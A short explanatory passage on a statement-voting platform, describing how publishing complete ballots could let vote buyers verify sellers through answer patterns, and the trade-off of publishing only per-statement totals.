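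Publishing complete ballots could also help vote buyers check that sellers voted as agreed. With three possible answers to each of dozens of statements, a ballot can be distinctive enough to identify the participant. A buyer could assign each seller a pattern of answers to the unimportant statements, then look for that pattern in the published data to see how the seller voted on the important ones. Publishing only the totals for each statement would prevent this, but outsiders could not then recalculate the opinion groups.
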